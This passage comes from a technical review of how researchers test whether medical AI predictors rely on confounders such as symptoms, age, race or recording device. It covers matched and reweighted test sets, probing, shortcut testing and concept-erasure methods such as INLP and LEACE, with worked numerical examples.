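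To build the matched test set, the researchers grouped people by recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no answers about symptoms and asthma. They then took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, 907 of each in total. The AUC on this set was 0.619 (95% interval 0.594 to 0.644). The often-quoted fall from 0.846 to 0.619 somewhat exaggerates the effect of matching, because the two scores come from networks trained on different splits. The network that scored 0.619 on the matched set scored 0.800 on its own unmatched test set.

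They also looked at the 88 largest groups separately. In 84 of them, the interval for the AUC included 0.62, so there was no sign that the network worked well for some groups and failed for others. Plots of the network's representation were consistent with these results. In the unmatched test set, infected people formed a cluster, and so did people with a cough. In the matched set, people with a cough still clustered, but infected people did not.

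To see how useful the audio would be in practice, Coppock and colleagues built a test set resembling the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people. A predictor using symptoms and demographics scored 0.757, the audio network 0.733, and a predictor using both 0.787. The 0.030 gain from adding audio was statistically clear. It might come from a signal specific to COVID-19, or from audio measuring the symptoms more finely, since a yes-or-no question about coughing doesn't record how bad the cough is. When the researchers converted the results into infections prevented, neither the predictor without audio nor the combined one was better in every scenario.

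Researchers still publish unmatched scores on these recordings. *SympCoughNet* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.947 for a network that received both coughs and symptoms, on a test set not matched on symptoms. Participants were recruited in a way that tied symptoms so closely to infection that this score is little evidence that infection can be detected from the coughs.

### What explains the remaining 0.62?

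A score of 0.62 is still better than guessing. Coppock and colleagues tried to find out whether it came from COVID-19 or from something they hadn't measured, such as background noise or unreported symptoms.

In their first attempt, the researchers trained deliberately weak classifiers on a few summary numbers from each recording. With up to about 14 numbers, these classifiers couldn't reliably tell coughing from laughing. The researchers reasoned that such a classifier was too crude to detect COVID-19, so when it classified someone correctly, the recording probably contained a confounder. After they removed everyone it had classified correctly, the main network's balanced accuracy fell from about 0.60 to 0.51. This is weak evidence, because removing the people one classifier gets right lowers the score of any other classifier that tends to get the same people right, whatever the reason.

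The second attempt replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, which should have removed any sound found only in people with COVID-19. The AUC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.50. The researchers took the remaining 0.05 as a sign of unmeasured confounding, though a hoarse voice from another illness could have a similar effect. They describe the results of both attempts as inconclusive.

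### Matching the training data instead

Testing a frozen predictor on matched people shows how well it works without help from the confounders. Researchers can also match the training data and train a new predictor on it, which shows whether the data contain another signal that the predictor can learn.

*Artificial intelligence identifies individuals with prediabetes using single-lead electrocardiograms* reports the second kind of test. The researchers used propensity scores to balance age, sex, body mass index, smoking, alcohol and high blood pressure, then retrained their network on the matched data. The retrained network had an AUC of 0.789 on the test set. This is good evidence that the heart recordings contain information about blood sugar beyond those six variables. It doesn't show how much the original network relied on the six variables, because retraining produced a different network.

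Coppock and colleagues retrained their network on 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people with matching symptoms. Its AUC on the matched test set rose only from 0.619 to 0.635, so the first network had probably not missed much audible evidence of infection. But the retrained network scored 0.760 on the unmatched test set, presumably because some of the sounds it had learned were also more common in people with symptoms. Matching the training data therefore doesn't make an unmatched test score trustworthy.

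### Reweighting a test of ECG models

Instead of discarding people, researchers can count some more heavily than others. To make disease and a confounder independent, each person gets the weight

w = p(y) × p(u) / p(y, u)

where p(y) is the share of people with the same disease status, p(u) is the share with the same value of the confounder, and p(y, u) is the share with both. In the invented study, 12% of people have heart disease, half are over 60, and 10% are both. An ill person over 60 gets a weight of 0.12 × 0.5 / 0.10 = 0.6, and a younger ill person gets 0.12 × 0.5 / 0.02 = 3. Both age groups then count as 120 ill people.

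Large weights reduce precision. The effective number of people is (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 240² / 432, so the 240 ill people provide about as much information as 133 with equal weights. If nobody under 60 had the disease, there would be no one to give extra weight to and the method would fail.

Weights can also reverse an association, which makes reliance on a confounder easier to see than removing the association does. If younger people had the higher disease rate, the rule that uses only age would fall from 0.69 to 0.31, while the rule that uses only rhythm would stay at 0.70.

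Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, used this approach to test foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that other people build predictors on. They took 8,888 ECGs recorded on two devices at one site. On one device 82% of the ECGs were normal, and on the other 29%. They fitted two linear probes to the frozen representation from a model called ECGFounder. The "exposed" probe learned from the data as they were, and the "control" probe learned from data weighted to make device and diagnosis independent. They then tested both probes on the same held-out ECGs, first weighted to keep the original association and then to reverse it:

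G = (exposed, original − exposed, reversed) − (control, original − control, reversed)

Each term is an AUC. The control probe is there because reweighting changes which patients count most, and this could affect any predictor.

For ECGFounder, G was 0.023, so training the probe on the original data made it slightly more dependent on the device. For a smaller model, CLEF-Small, G was 0.060. For a pair of devices with almost no natural association with the diagnosis, G was 0.00007, as expected. The researchers also created a shortcut themselves by processing brain recordings in a way that correlated with the diagnosis. G was about 0.2 in that case, so the test can detect a strong shortcut.

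In the ECG result, the probes may have been responding to the patients' ages, for example, rather than to any trace of the device. The two devices had served different patients at different times, so a predictor that used only age, sex and the year of recording had a G of 0.061.

### When a matched score misleads

Matching balances only recorded variables. One remedy is to match on a broad label as well, such as the hospital or recruitment route. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) presents a method intended to work without a list of confounders. The method varies how many of the patients with the highest predicted scores are in the test set and checks whether the predictor still ranks patients correctly. With five pathology foundation models and 1,038 breast cancer patients, it flagged predictions of mutations in the gene TP53 as unstable in up to 68% of the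 data splits. Such a flag is a reason to look for a confounder, but it doesn't identify one.

Matching also shrinks the sample, but this reduces precision only slightly when healthy people are plentiful. The invented study loses 1,520 of its 1,760 healthy people, yet the standard error of the rhythm rule's AUC rises from 0.017 to 0.019, because the number of ill people was already the main limit on precision. Losing ill people reduces precision much more. Researchers can avoid some of these losses by allowing several controls per patient, using strata or weights, or recruiting matched people from the start, as Coppock and colleagues advise.

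Matching on something that the disease causes removes real signal, as in the earlier example of a fast pulse. COVID-19 causes coughing, so 0.619 is the right score for judging whether audio reveals anything beyond the reported symptoms. It is too low as a measure of how well audio can identify infected people in the general population, where the network scored 0.733.

Finally, matched cases can be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. People without COVID-19 who have a cough and a sore throat probably have another respiratory infection, which is harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than good health is. A random sample of the same size doesn't control for this, because it contains easier cases. A better control is to give the same matched cases to a method known to work, such as a panel of radiologists reading X-rays for fractures. If the radiologists still find the fractures and the model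 doesn't, the difficulty of the cases can't explain the model's failure.

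## Testing whether an encoded confounder is used

Besides matching the test data, researchers can examine a predictor's internals to find out whether it uses a confounder. The easiest first step is to replace the trained network's last layer, which turns the representation into a diagnosis, with a probe trained to predict the confounder. If the probe fails, a linear predictor on that representation probably makes little use of the confounder. If the probe succeeds, the predictor could be using the confounder, but researchers need further tests to tell whether it does.

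The best-known example is race in medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally don't think is possible. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Predicting race from age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of only 0.65.

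Those networks recognised race because the researchers had trained them to. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes a probe of networks trained for other tasks. The researchers froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and fitted a new last layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC was 0.83 when they used a network trained to recognise individual patients.

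Gichoya and colleagues present evidence that networks can recognise race, and write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. But they acknowledge that their study didn't establish any new disparities. They relied on other researchers' evidence of unequal performance, and neither set of evidence shows that a disease detector used race.

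A probe for a confounder can also rely on a shortcut, so it needs a baseline. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, the published version of Duffy and colleagues' heart ultrasound study, concludes that its networks predicted race through known confounders. For chest X-rays, the baseline of 0.65 suggests that the known variables explain only part of the probe's 0.86.

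### Does more encoding go with more unfairness?

A predictor that uses age as a shortcut for detecting an enlarged heart tends to miss the condition in young patients and raise false alarms in old ones. Error rates that differ between groups may therefore indicate a shortcut, and researchers can check whether the difference is larger in models that encode the confounder more strongly.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models covered four diagnostic labels, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. For the "no finding" label, which means a clear X-ray, they measured how much more often a model wrongly cleared ill people in one group than in another. For the other three labels, all diseases, they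 compared the groups' rates of missed cases. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points.

Models tended to have larger gaps when a probe could read an attribute from them more easily. The correlation ranged from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and "no finding". The published p-values imply that each correlation covers about 24 to 34 models, far fewer than 3,456.

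Yang and colleagues then asked how to choose a model for use at other hospitals using only data from the first hospital. Choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller fairness gaps on five outside datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the first hospital's data. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, models that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

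This is good evidence that encoding is a warning sign, but the correlations don't show that encoding caused the gaps. The models were trained with different settings, which could affect both the encoding and the gaps. A model trained at a higher learning rate, for example, might encode less of everything and also apply its threshold differently across groups.

### What a successful probe leaves open

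Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a probe can succeed when the predictor doesn't use the information. Suppose a representation has two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance. A disease predictor and a race probe could combine them like this:

disease score = x₁ + x₂

race score = x₁ − x₂

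Suppose a disease predictor and a race probe both use the same two numbers from a representation. The probe could predict race perfectly, but if the two scores are uncorrelated, knowing someone's race score wouldn't help to guess their disease score. The probe learns its own weights, so we can't infer the disease predictor's weights from the probe's success.

Glocker and colleagues then fitted race probes to four networks, using chest X-rays from Stanford. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from the other two.

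| The network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, yet race was as easy to predict from its representations as from the disease detector's. Training on disease therefore hadn't made race more accessible. Anyone who reports a probe for a confounder should include this control, which resembles the untrained layers that Hewitt and Liang used for language models. The control doesn't show that the disease detector makes no use of race, though, because a predictor can use information that was there before training.

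Glocker and colleagues combined three methods to test whether the detector used the information about race that it encoded. They first resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had found that classifiers wrongly cleared patients from under-served groups more often. In the Stanford data, the detector wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients with an abnormality and 20% of White ones. After resampling, both figures were 20%, so differences in the test set's makeup probably explain that gap. Resampling did not close a second gap. The detector found fluid around the lungs in 71% of the Black patients who had it and 77% of the White ones before resampling, and in 72% and 78% after.

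Next, they trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the original network, so forcing it to encode sex and race had little effect on disease detection.

Finally, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the representations vary most. In the disease detector, the first direction separated ill from healthy people, but there was no visible separation by race or sex. In the network trained on all three, sex dominated the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race was mostly in the third and fourth.

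Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detector used race, but warned that plots can miss weak effects. The detector's last layer weights each of 1,024 numbers, so it can use directions other than the four with the most variation. Its scores for fluid also differed between Black and White patients.

### Thirteen detectors and a vote

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, tried to make the search for shortcuts more reliable by combining many detectors in a software package. Their criterion for a shortcut is

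I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E is the representation, A is an attribute such as sex, and Y is the target. The I stands for conditional mutual information. It is above zero if, among people with the same value of the target, knowing the representation helps to predict the attribute.

The package has 20 detectors, and the researchers benchmarked the 13 that need only the representations and labels. The main simulation used 12 of these, because the other one needs two attributes at once. Each simulated representation was a list of random numbers, and the researchers shifted a few of those numbers by a set amount between two groups.

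Three detectors raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shift, so an alarm from any of them alone is not evidence of a shift. One looks for a main direction of difference between the groups, another for a small set of numbers sufficient for a prediction, and the third compares how often each group gets a positive prediction.

The researchers eliminated the false alarms by requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree. In the simulation, four detectors never raised an alarm, however large the shift, because they rely on details of training or prediction that the random numbers lacked. Three others always raised one, so reaching seven required four of the remaining five. The rule caught every shift of half a standard deviation or more but missed every shift of 0.2 standard deviations. With representations of 512 numbers, two of those five also raised an alarm every time on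 data without a shift, so a false alarm then required only two more detectors.

The larger problem is that the criterion detects whether a confounder is encoded, not whether a predictor uses it. The simulation added a difference between groups but no predictor that relied on it. Chest X-rays will almost always meet the criterion for sex, because men's and women's chests differ regardless of disease.

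The criterion can also miss a complete shortcut. Suppose a hospital scans everyone with a disease on one machine and everyone without it on another. Within each group, the machine never varies, so the conditional mutual information is zero, even though a predictor could get a perfect score just by recognising the machine.

Cajas and colleagues accept that detecting an attribute in a representation doesn't show that a model relies on it. On the Stanford X-rays, three to five of the ten more trustworthy detectors flagged sex, depending on the network, and three or four flagged race. Within each network, the same detectors flagged race and age, which suggests that yes-or-no results are too crude to distinguish between attributes. The package is best used to screen for encoded attributes that deserve further testing.

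### Shortcut testing

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a network encodes the confounder and see what happens to its predictions. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, call their version of this ShorT. For age and fluid around the lungs, it works as follows:

1. Give the network two last layers, one that predicts fluid and one that predicts age. Both read the same representation.
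2. During training, multiply the age layer's influence on the rest of the network by a number k.
3. Train the network with 25 values of k and five random starts for each, which makes 125 networks.
4. Freeze each network and fit a new linear probe for age. Its average error measures how strongly the network encodes age.
5. Measure how much each network's error rates vary with age.
6. Compute the rank correlation between the two measurements across the networks.

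In step 2, the network learns by following gradients, which give the direction in which to change its weights to reduce an error. The shared part of the network changes in proportion to

−(gradient of fluid error + k × gradient of age error)

When k is zero, the network is trained only to detect fluid. A positive k also rewards it for encoding age, while a negative k reverses the age gradient, so the network learns to make age harder to read. Across the 125 networks, the probe's error covered most of the range between 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age.

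For step 5, the researchers fitted two curves showing the chance of a positive result at each age, one for people with fluid and one for people without it. The unfairness score s is the average of the two curves' slopes, ignoring sign. Over ten years of age, the odds of a positive result change by a factor of about e^(10s), so a score of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade.

The researchers ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. In the original data, people with fluid were 3.1 years older on average than people without it. They dropped some patients to widen this gap to 11.2 years in a biased version and to roughly remove it in a balanced one. They also tested whether networks use race to detect an enlarged heart and age to identify skin conditions.

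| Target and confounder | Measure of encoding | Correlation with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and age, original data | Error in age | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Fluid and age, biased data | Error in age | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid and age, balanced data | Error in age | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Enlarged heart and race | AUC for race | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | Error in age | −0.177 | 0.075 |

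A larger error in age means weaker encoding. A negative correlation in the age rows therefore means that networks that encoded age less were also fairer, which is the pattern a shortcut should produce. For race, a higher AUC means stronger encoding, so a positive correlation suggests a shortcut.

The first three rows are a good check on the method because the link was strong when the researchers had strengthened the association between age and fluid, weak in the original data, and undetectable when they had removed it. In the biased data, the networks with the weakest encoding were about half as unfair as the others and only slightly less accurate.

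### Equal encoding, different unfairness

ShorT also produced the clearest evidence that a probe's score can't replace a test of whether a network uses the confounder. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose age probes had similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The 24 networks trained on balanced data had an average unfairness score of 0.0016, or about 1.6% per decade. The 43 trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, which is 24 times as high and equals about 47% per decade.

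This is compatible with the correlations that Yang and colleagues found. Within one dataset, the association between age and disease is fixed, so a network that encodes age more strongly has more age information it can use to predict disease. The association differs between datasets, so the same amount of encoding can be harmful in one but not in another.

Encoding and unfairness can also occur together without a detectable link, as in the skin network. People with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than people with other conditions. The network encoded age strongly and was worse at recognising acne in older people, but weakening the encoding didn't reliably make it fairer. Perhaps acne looks different in older people, or the network was trained on too few examples of older people with acne.

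But the evidence against a shortcut is weak. The correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Its p-value implies a sample of about 100 networks, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

### When the confounder partly causes the disease

A shortcut is usually defined as something that fails when conditions change. Brown and colleagues use a different definition for ShorT because age affects the risk of many diseases, so a good diagnosis may need to take it into account. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the predictor less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides what "considerably" means.

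The enlarged heart case is easier to judge. Some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original gained nothing from relying on race. For fluid in the original data, networks that encoded age more weakly were slightly fairer but less accurate. Whether relying on age counts as a shortcut here depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for fairness.

This definition doesn't require data from a new hospital, but a network that looks fair on the data at hand might still fail elsewhere, as Yang and colleagues found for several combinations of label and attribute.

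### How a fairness measure can hide use

ShorT can detect the use of a confounder only if that use affects the chosen measure of unfairness. Brown and colleagues computed their measure from yes-or-no results, which depend on a threshold. In the invented heart disease study, for example, one predictor gives two points for an irregular heartbeat and one for being over 60.

| Points needed for a positive result | Ill people detected, over 60 | Ill people detected, younger | False alarms, over 60 | False alarms, younger |
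|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The predictor uses age in every row, since turning 60 always adds a point. But with a threshold of two points, its error rates are the same in both age groups, so a test that compares error rates would not detect this. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds would show that the predictor uses age.

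Using a confounder can make a predictor look fairer. If a disease is harder to see in older people, a predictor that raises their scores may detect it equally often at every age. Weakening the encoding of age would then make the error rates less equal, which is the opposite of the result that indicates a shortcut in ShorT.

The result also depends on how well the intervention works. If changing k barely affects how well a probe can predict age, the correlation is unreliable, so researchers should check the range of encoding first. Small subgroups make the unfairness measure noisy. The correlation also doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does, since with enough networks even a very small effect would be statistically significant.

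Retraining is the biggest practical obstacle. Testing one confounder with one target took 125 training runs, so testing all 16 combinations of label and attribute in Yang and colleagues' study would take 2,000.

### Comparing weights in a frozen model

Someone who uses a foundation model usually can't retrain it. They could still run a version of ShorT by adding a small trainable layer on top of the frozen representation and varying the age gradient in that layer. This would test the new predictor, not the foundation model.

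Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, offer a cheaper alternative. They fit a probe for the confounder and compare its weights, v, with the weights of the target predictor, w:

similarity = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

The similarity between the two sets of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Before comparing them, the researchers express both sets in terms of the main directions in which the representations vary.

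They tried this on a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A probe could recognise the scanner with an AUC of 0.914, but its weights were not very similar to those for the body parts. They then chose training images so that about 70% of those for each body part came from a single scanner. The similarity rose, most clearly in a network that they had also trained to recognise the scanner, so the method can detect a strong, deliberately planted shortcut.

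It can't show the direction of the dependence. As Wong and colleagues note, the body-part predictor might be using signs of the scanner, or the scanner probe might be using the body part.

A similarity of zero doesn't prove independence either. Suppose the representation varies in two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The target predictor's weights are (1, 1) and the probe's are (1, −1), so their similarity is zero. But both scores depend mostly on the first direction, and their correlation is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Researchers should also compute the correlation between the two scores on held-out people, separately for each value of the target.

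Interpreting a high similarity also takes judgement. In a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix, the weights for the target were moderately similar to those for pixel spacing, the real distance that one pixel covers. The researchers regard this as expected because pixel spacing is known to affect the network's performance. But pixel spacing depends on how someone took the image, so it could be a shortcut.

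### Which encoded attributes matter most?

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) measures encoding and use separately for 24 patient attributes, with frozen representations from six models and linear predictors of ten X-ray findings. To measure use, it subtracts the part of the representation that an attribute linearly predicts, refits the predictor, and records how far its AUC falls.

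| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of these attributes to predict from the representation, but removing it lowered AUC the most. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding, measured by the odds ratio, best predicted the fall in AUC and explained 51% of its variation. For example, if 40% of people with heart failure have fluid around the lungs and 20% of other people do, the odds ratio is (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.7. For binary attributes, adding the probe's score explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation.

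This agrees with the results from ShorT's balanced data, in which networks encoded age but using it would have done little to improve their predictions. Anyone with many encoded attributes to test can therefore start with those most strongly associated with the target. Some of these, such as heart failure, will be part of the illness rather than confounders.

If performance barely falls when an attribute's linear signal is removed, a predictor can do without that signal, but the original predictor may still have used it. Kim and colleagues refitted the predictor after subtracting the signal, so it could compensate with other information. More flexible probes could also still detect sex and race after the subtraction.

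The study also found that removing race hardly changed the gap in AUC between racial groups. The gap, measured as the highest AUC among four groups minus the lowest, was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 afterwards. The researchers infer that the gap doesn't come from linear use of race.

AUC within a group can't detect the simplest kind of use, which weakens that inference. Suppose a predictor adds two points to the score of every Black patient. Their order stays the same, and so does their AUC, but more of them cross the threshold for a positive result. If the predictor's weights stay fixed, subtracting the linear effect of race also shifts every score in a group by the same amount, so only the refitting could have changed any of the four AUCs. A better test would compare error rates at a fixed threshold before and after the removal. In the same study, the gaps between racial groups in some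 of those rates were more than twice as large as the gap in AUC.

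## Removing the confounder from the representation

When Kim and colleagues subtracted sex and race from their X-ray representations, they were running an ablation, which means taking out one source of information and measuring what happens to performance. For a confounder in a representation, the procedure is:

1. Using only the training people, fit a transformation that removes the confounder.
2. Apply it to the held-out people and check with new probes that the confounder is gone.
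3. Run the original predictor on the altered representation, or fit a new predictor to it.
4. Compare the score with the original score, and with the score after removing something irrelevant of the same size.

Running the original predictor on the transformed representation tests whether it relied on the removed information, while fitting a new one tests whether the remaining information is enough for the task. The results can differ a lot. *LEACE* (2023) describes an experiment on biographies represented by BERT, a language model. A linear classifier predicted each person's profession with 79.3% accuracy, but it recognised men and women in the same profession at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198. Removing gender from the representation lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 77.3% and the gap to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap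 to 0.158, evidently because the new classifier had found other information related to gender.

### Regressing out the confounder

The simplest way to remove a confounder is to regress each dimension of the representation on it:

zⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ × age + eⱼ

Here zⱼ is one of the numbers in the representation, and aⱼ and bⱼ are fitted. Researchers keep only the residual eⱼ, the part of zⱼ that a linear fit on age doesn't predict. Kim and colleagues did this, and Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, call it the default way to handle confounders in observational studies.

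The result is easy to misread. Suppose a representation contains a true signal that equals the target and has a correlation of 0.6 with age. All variables have a variance of 1. Regressing out age leaves

residual = signal − 0.6 × age

which has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Its covariance with the target is also 0.64, so R² is 0.64² / (0.64 × 1) = 0.64. The table compares this with a representation that contains only age.

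| Representation contains | R² before | R² after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True signal, correlation 0.6 with age | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Only age | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| True signal, correlation 0.9 with age | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Performance falls by 0.36 in both of the first two rows, although only the second predictor uses a shortcut. In the last row, the predictor loses most of its performance even though it uses no shortcut. A fall in performance therefore does not prove that the predictor used the confounder.

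When a linear predictor is refitted on the residuals, its R² equals the added value from the earlier comparison of B+H with B. The residuals are uncorrelated with age, so whatever they explain is in addition to what age explains. This kind of ablation therefore gives the same evidence as a baseline comparison and has the same weaknesses.

One of those weaknesses is that a score can persist because the confounder was not fully removed. In the earlier example of arterial damage, a linear fit on age explained only 75% of the variance between the groups. If a representation encoded only that curved effect of age, regressing out age linearly would leave residuals that explain the other 25%.

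The regression also has to come after the data split. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2019) compared ways to control for brain size when predicting sex from brain scans. Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation could push accuracy below chance. This regression leaves each dimension uncorrelated with brain size across the whole dataset, so a positive correlation in the training part implies a negative one in the test part, and the predictor learns the wrong sign. Fitting the regression within each training fold largely solved this. Balancing the groups by discarding people gave scores that were too high, because it tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify.

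### Projecting it out, one direction at a time

Regression needs to know each person's confounder, including for the people in the test set. Projection methods need it only for training. The best known is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear probe for the confounder and removes the direction that the probe uses:

z′ = z − w (w · z) / (w · w)

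The probe's weights are w, and its score on z′ is always zero. But a new probe trained on z′ can often still predict the confounder using a different direction, so INLP removes that direction too and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the representation just before the final prediction and ran the rest of the model unchanged. Originally, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which is why the figure is so high.)

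| Property removed | Accuracy of a probe for it | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
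| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column shows why the random control is necessary. Removing grammatical links lowered word accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors lowered it almost as much. The evidence that BERT uses these links is therefore thin, though Elazar and colleagues conclude that it does. The evidence for parts of speech is much better. Probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not lower accuracy, so the model's last step doesn't seem to need it.

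As a second control, the researchers gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final step, which should restore performance if INLP removed only the intended property. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical links, where it reached only 73.8%, so there INLP had also removed other useful information. This control is lenient, because retraining improves accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

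### Why a probe can remove the wrong thing

INLP relies on the probe's direction representing only the confounder. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even under ideal conditions. They assume that some dimensions contain only the confounder, others contain only the target's signal, and the confounder's dimensions are enough to predict it perfectly. A probe can still give weight to the target's signal if that separates the most difficult cases by a wider margin.

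Suppose a representation has two numbers, p for profession and g for gender, each either 1 or −1. The original predictor uses only p. The gender probe has learned the weights 0.6 for p and 0.8 for g, because the two are associated in the training data. Projecting out its direction changes the profession number to

p′ = p − 0.6 × (0.6p + 0.8g) = 0.64p − 0.48g

People with p = 1 now score 0.16 if g is 1 and 1.12 if g is −1. The predictor didn't depend on gender before the removal, but now it does. In amnesic probing, a drop in its accuracy would count as evidence that it had been using gender before the removal.

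Further rounds can't undo the mixing, and each one generally shrinks the representation. Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on natural language inference, sentiment, detecting mentions in tweets, and an artificial task. The stronger the association between target and confounder, the more of the target's signal INLP removed, until the predictor was guessing at random. When they started with a predictor that didn't use the confounder, INLP either made it use the confounder or made it less accurate.

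### Erasing the confounder in one step

Much of the damage from INLP is avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with removing a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of male and female words. Removing that one direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

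*LEACE* explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that the following three statements are equivalent for a confounder with separate categories, such as sex:

- No linear probe can predict the confounder better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, such as log-loss.
- The average representation is the same in every category.
- Every dimension of the representation has zero covariance with the confounder.

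Least-squares concept erasure (also LEACE) is the linear transformation that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the representation. For one confounder c, its formula reduces to two regressions. The first one predicts the confounder from the whole representation, which gives an estimate ĉ for each person. The second regresses each dimension on that estimate and keeps the residual:

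z′ = z − (ĉ − mean of c) × Cov(z, c) / Var(ĉ)

LEACE is similar to ordinary confound regression, but it uses an estimate of the confounder from the representation instead of the recorded value. It therefore doesn't require the age or sex of the people in the test set.

Switching from INLP to LEACE changed a finding about BERT. To remove information about 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed 17. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, but LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The INLP result was probably due in part to the hundreds of extra directions it removed.

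The same researchers then erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models, fitting each layer's eraser after applying those for the earlier layers. They measured how badly each model predicted text, in bits per byte.

| Model | Original | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL, an older one-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
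| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

This is strong evidence that the models depend on the erased directions, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Even LEACE may remove more than intended. The erased Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which would score 2.66 on Pythia's test data. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context.

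LEACE also has the problem shown in the first table. If profession and gender each have their own dimension and correlate at 0.6, LEACE changes the profession value from p to p − 0.6g, where g is the gender value, just as ordinary regression would.

### Checking that the confounder is gone

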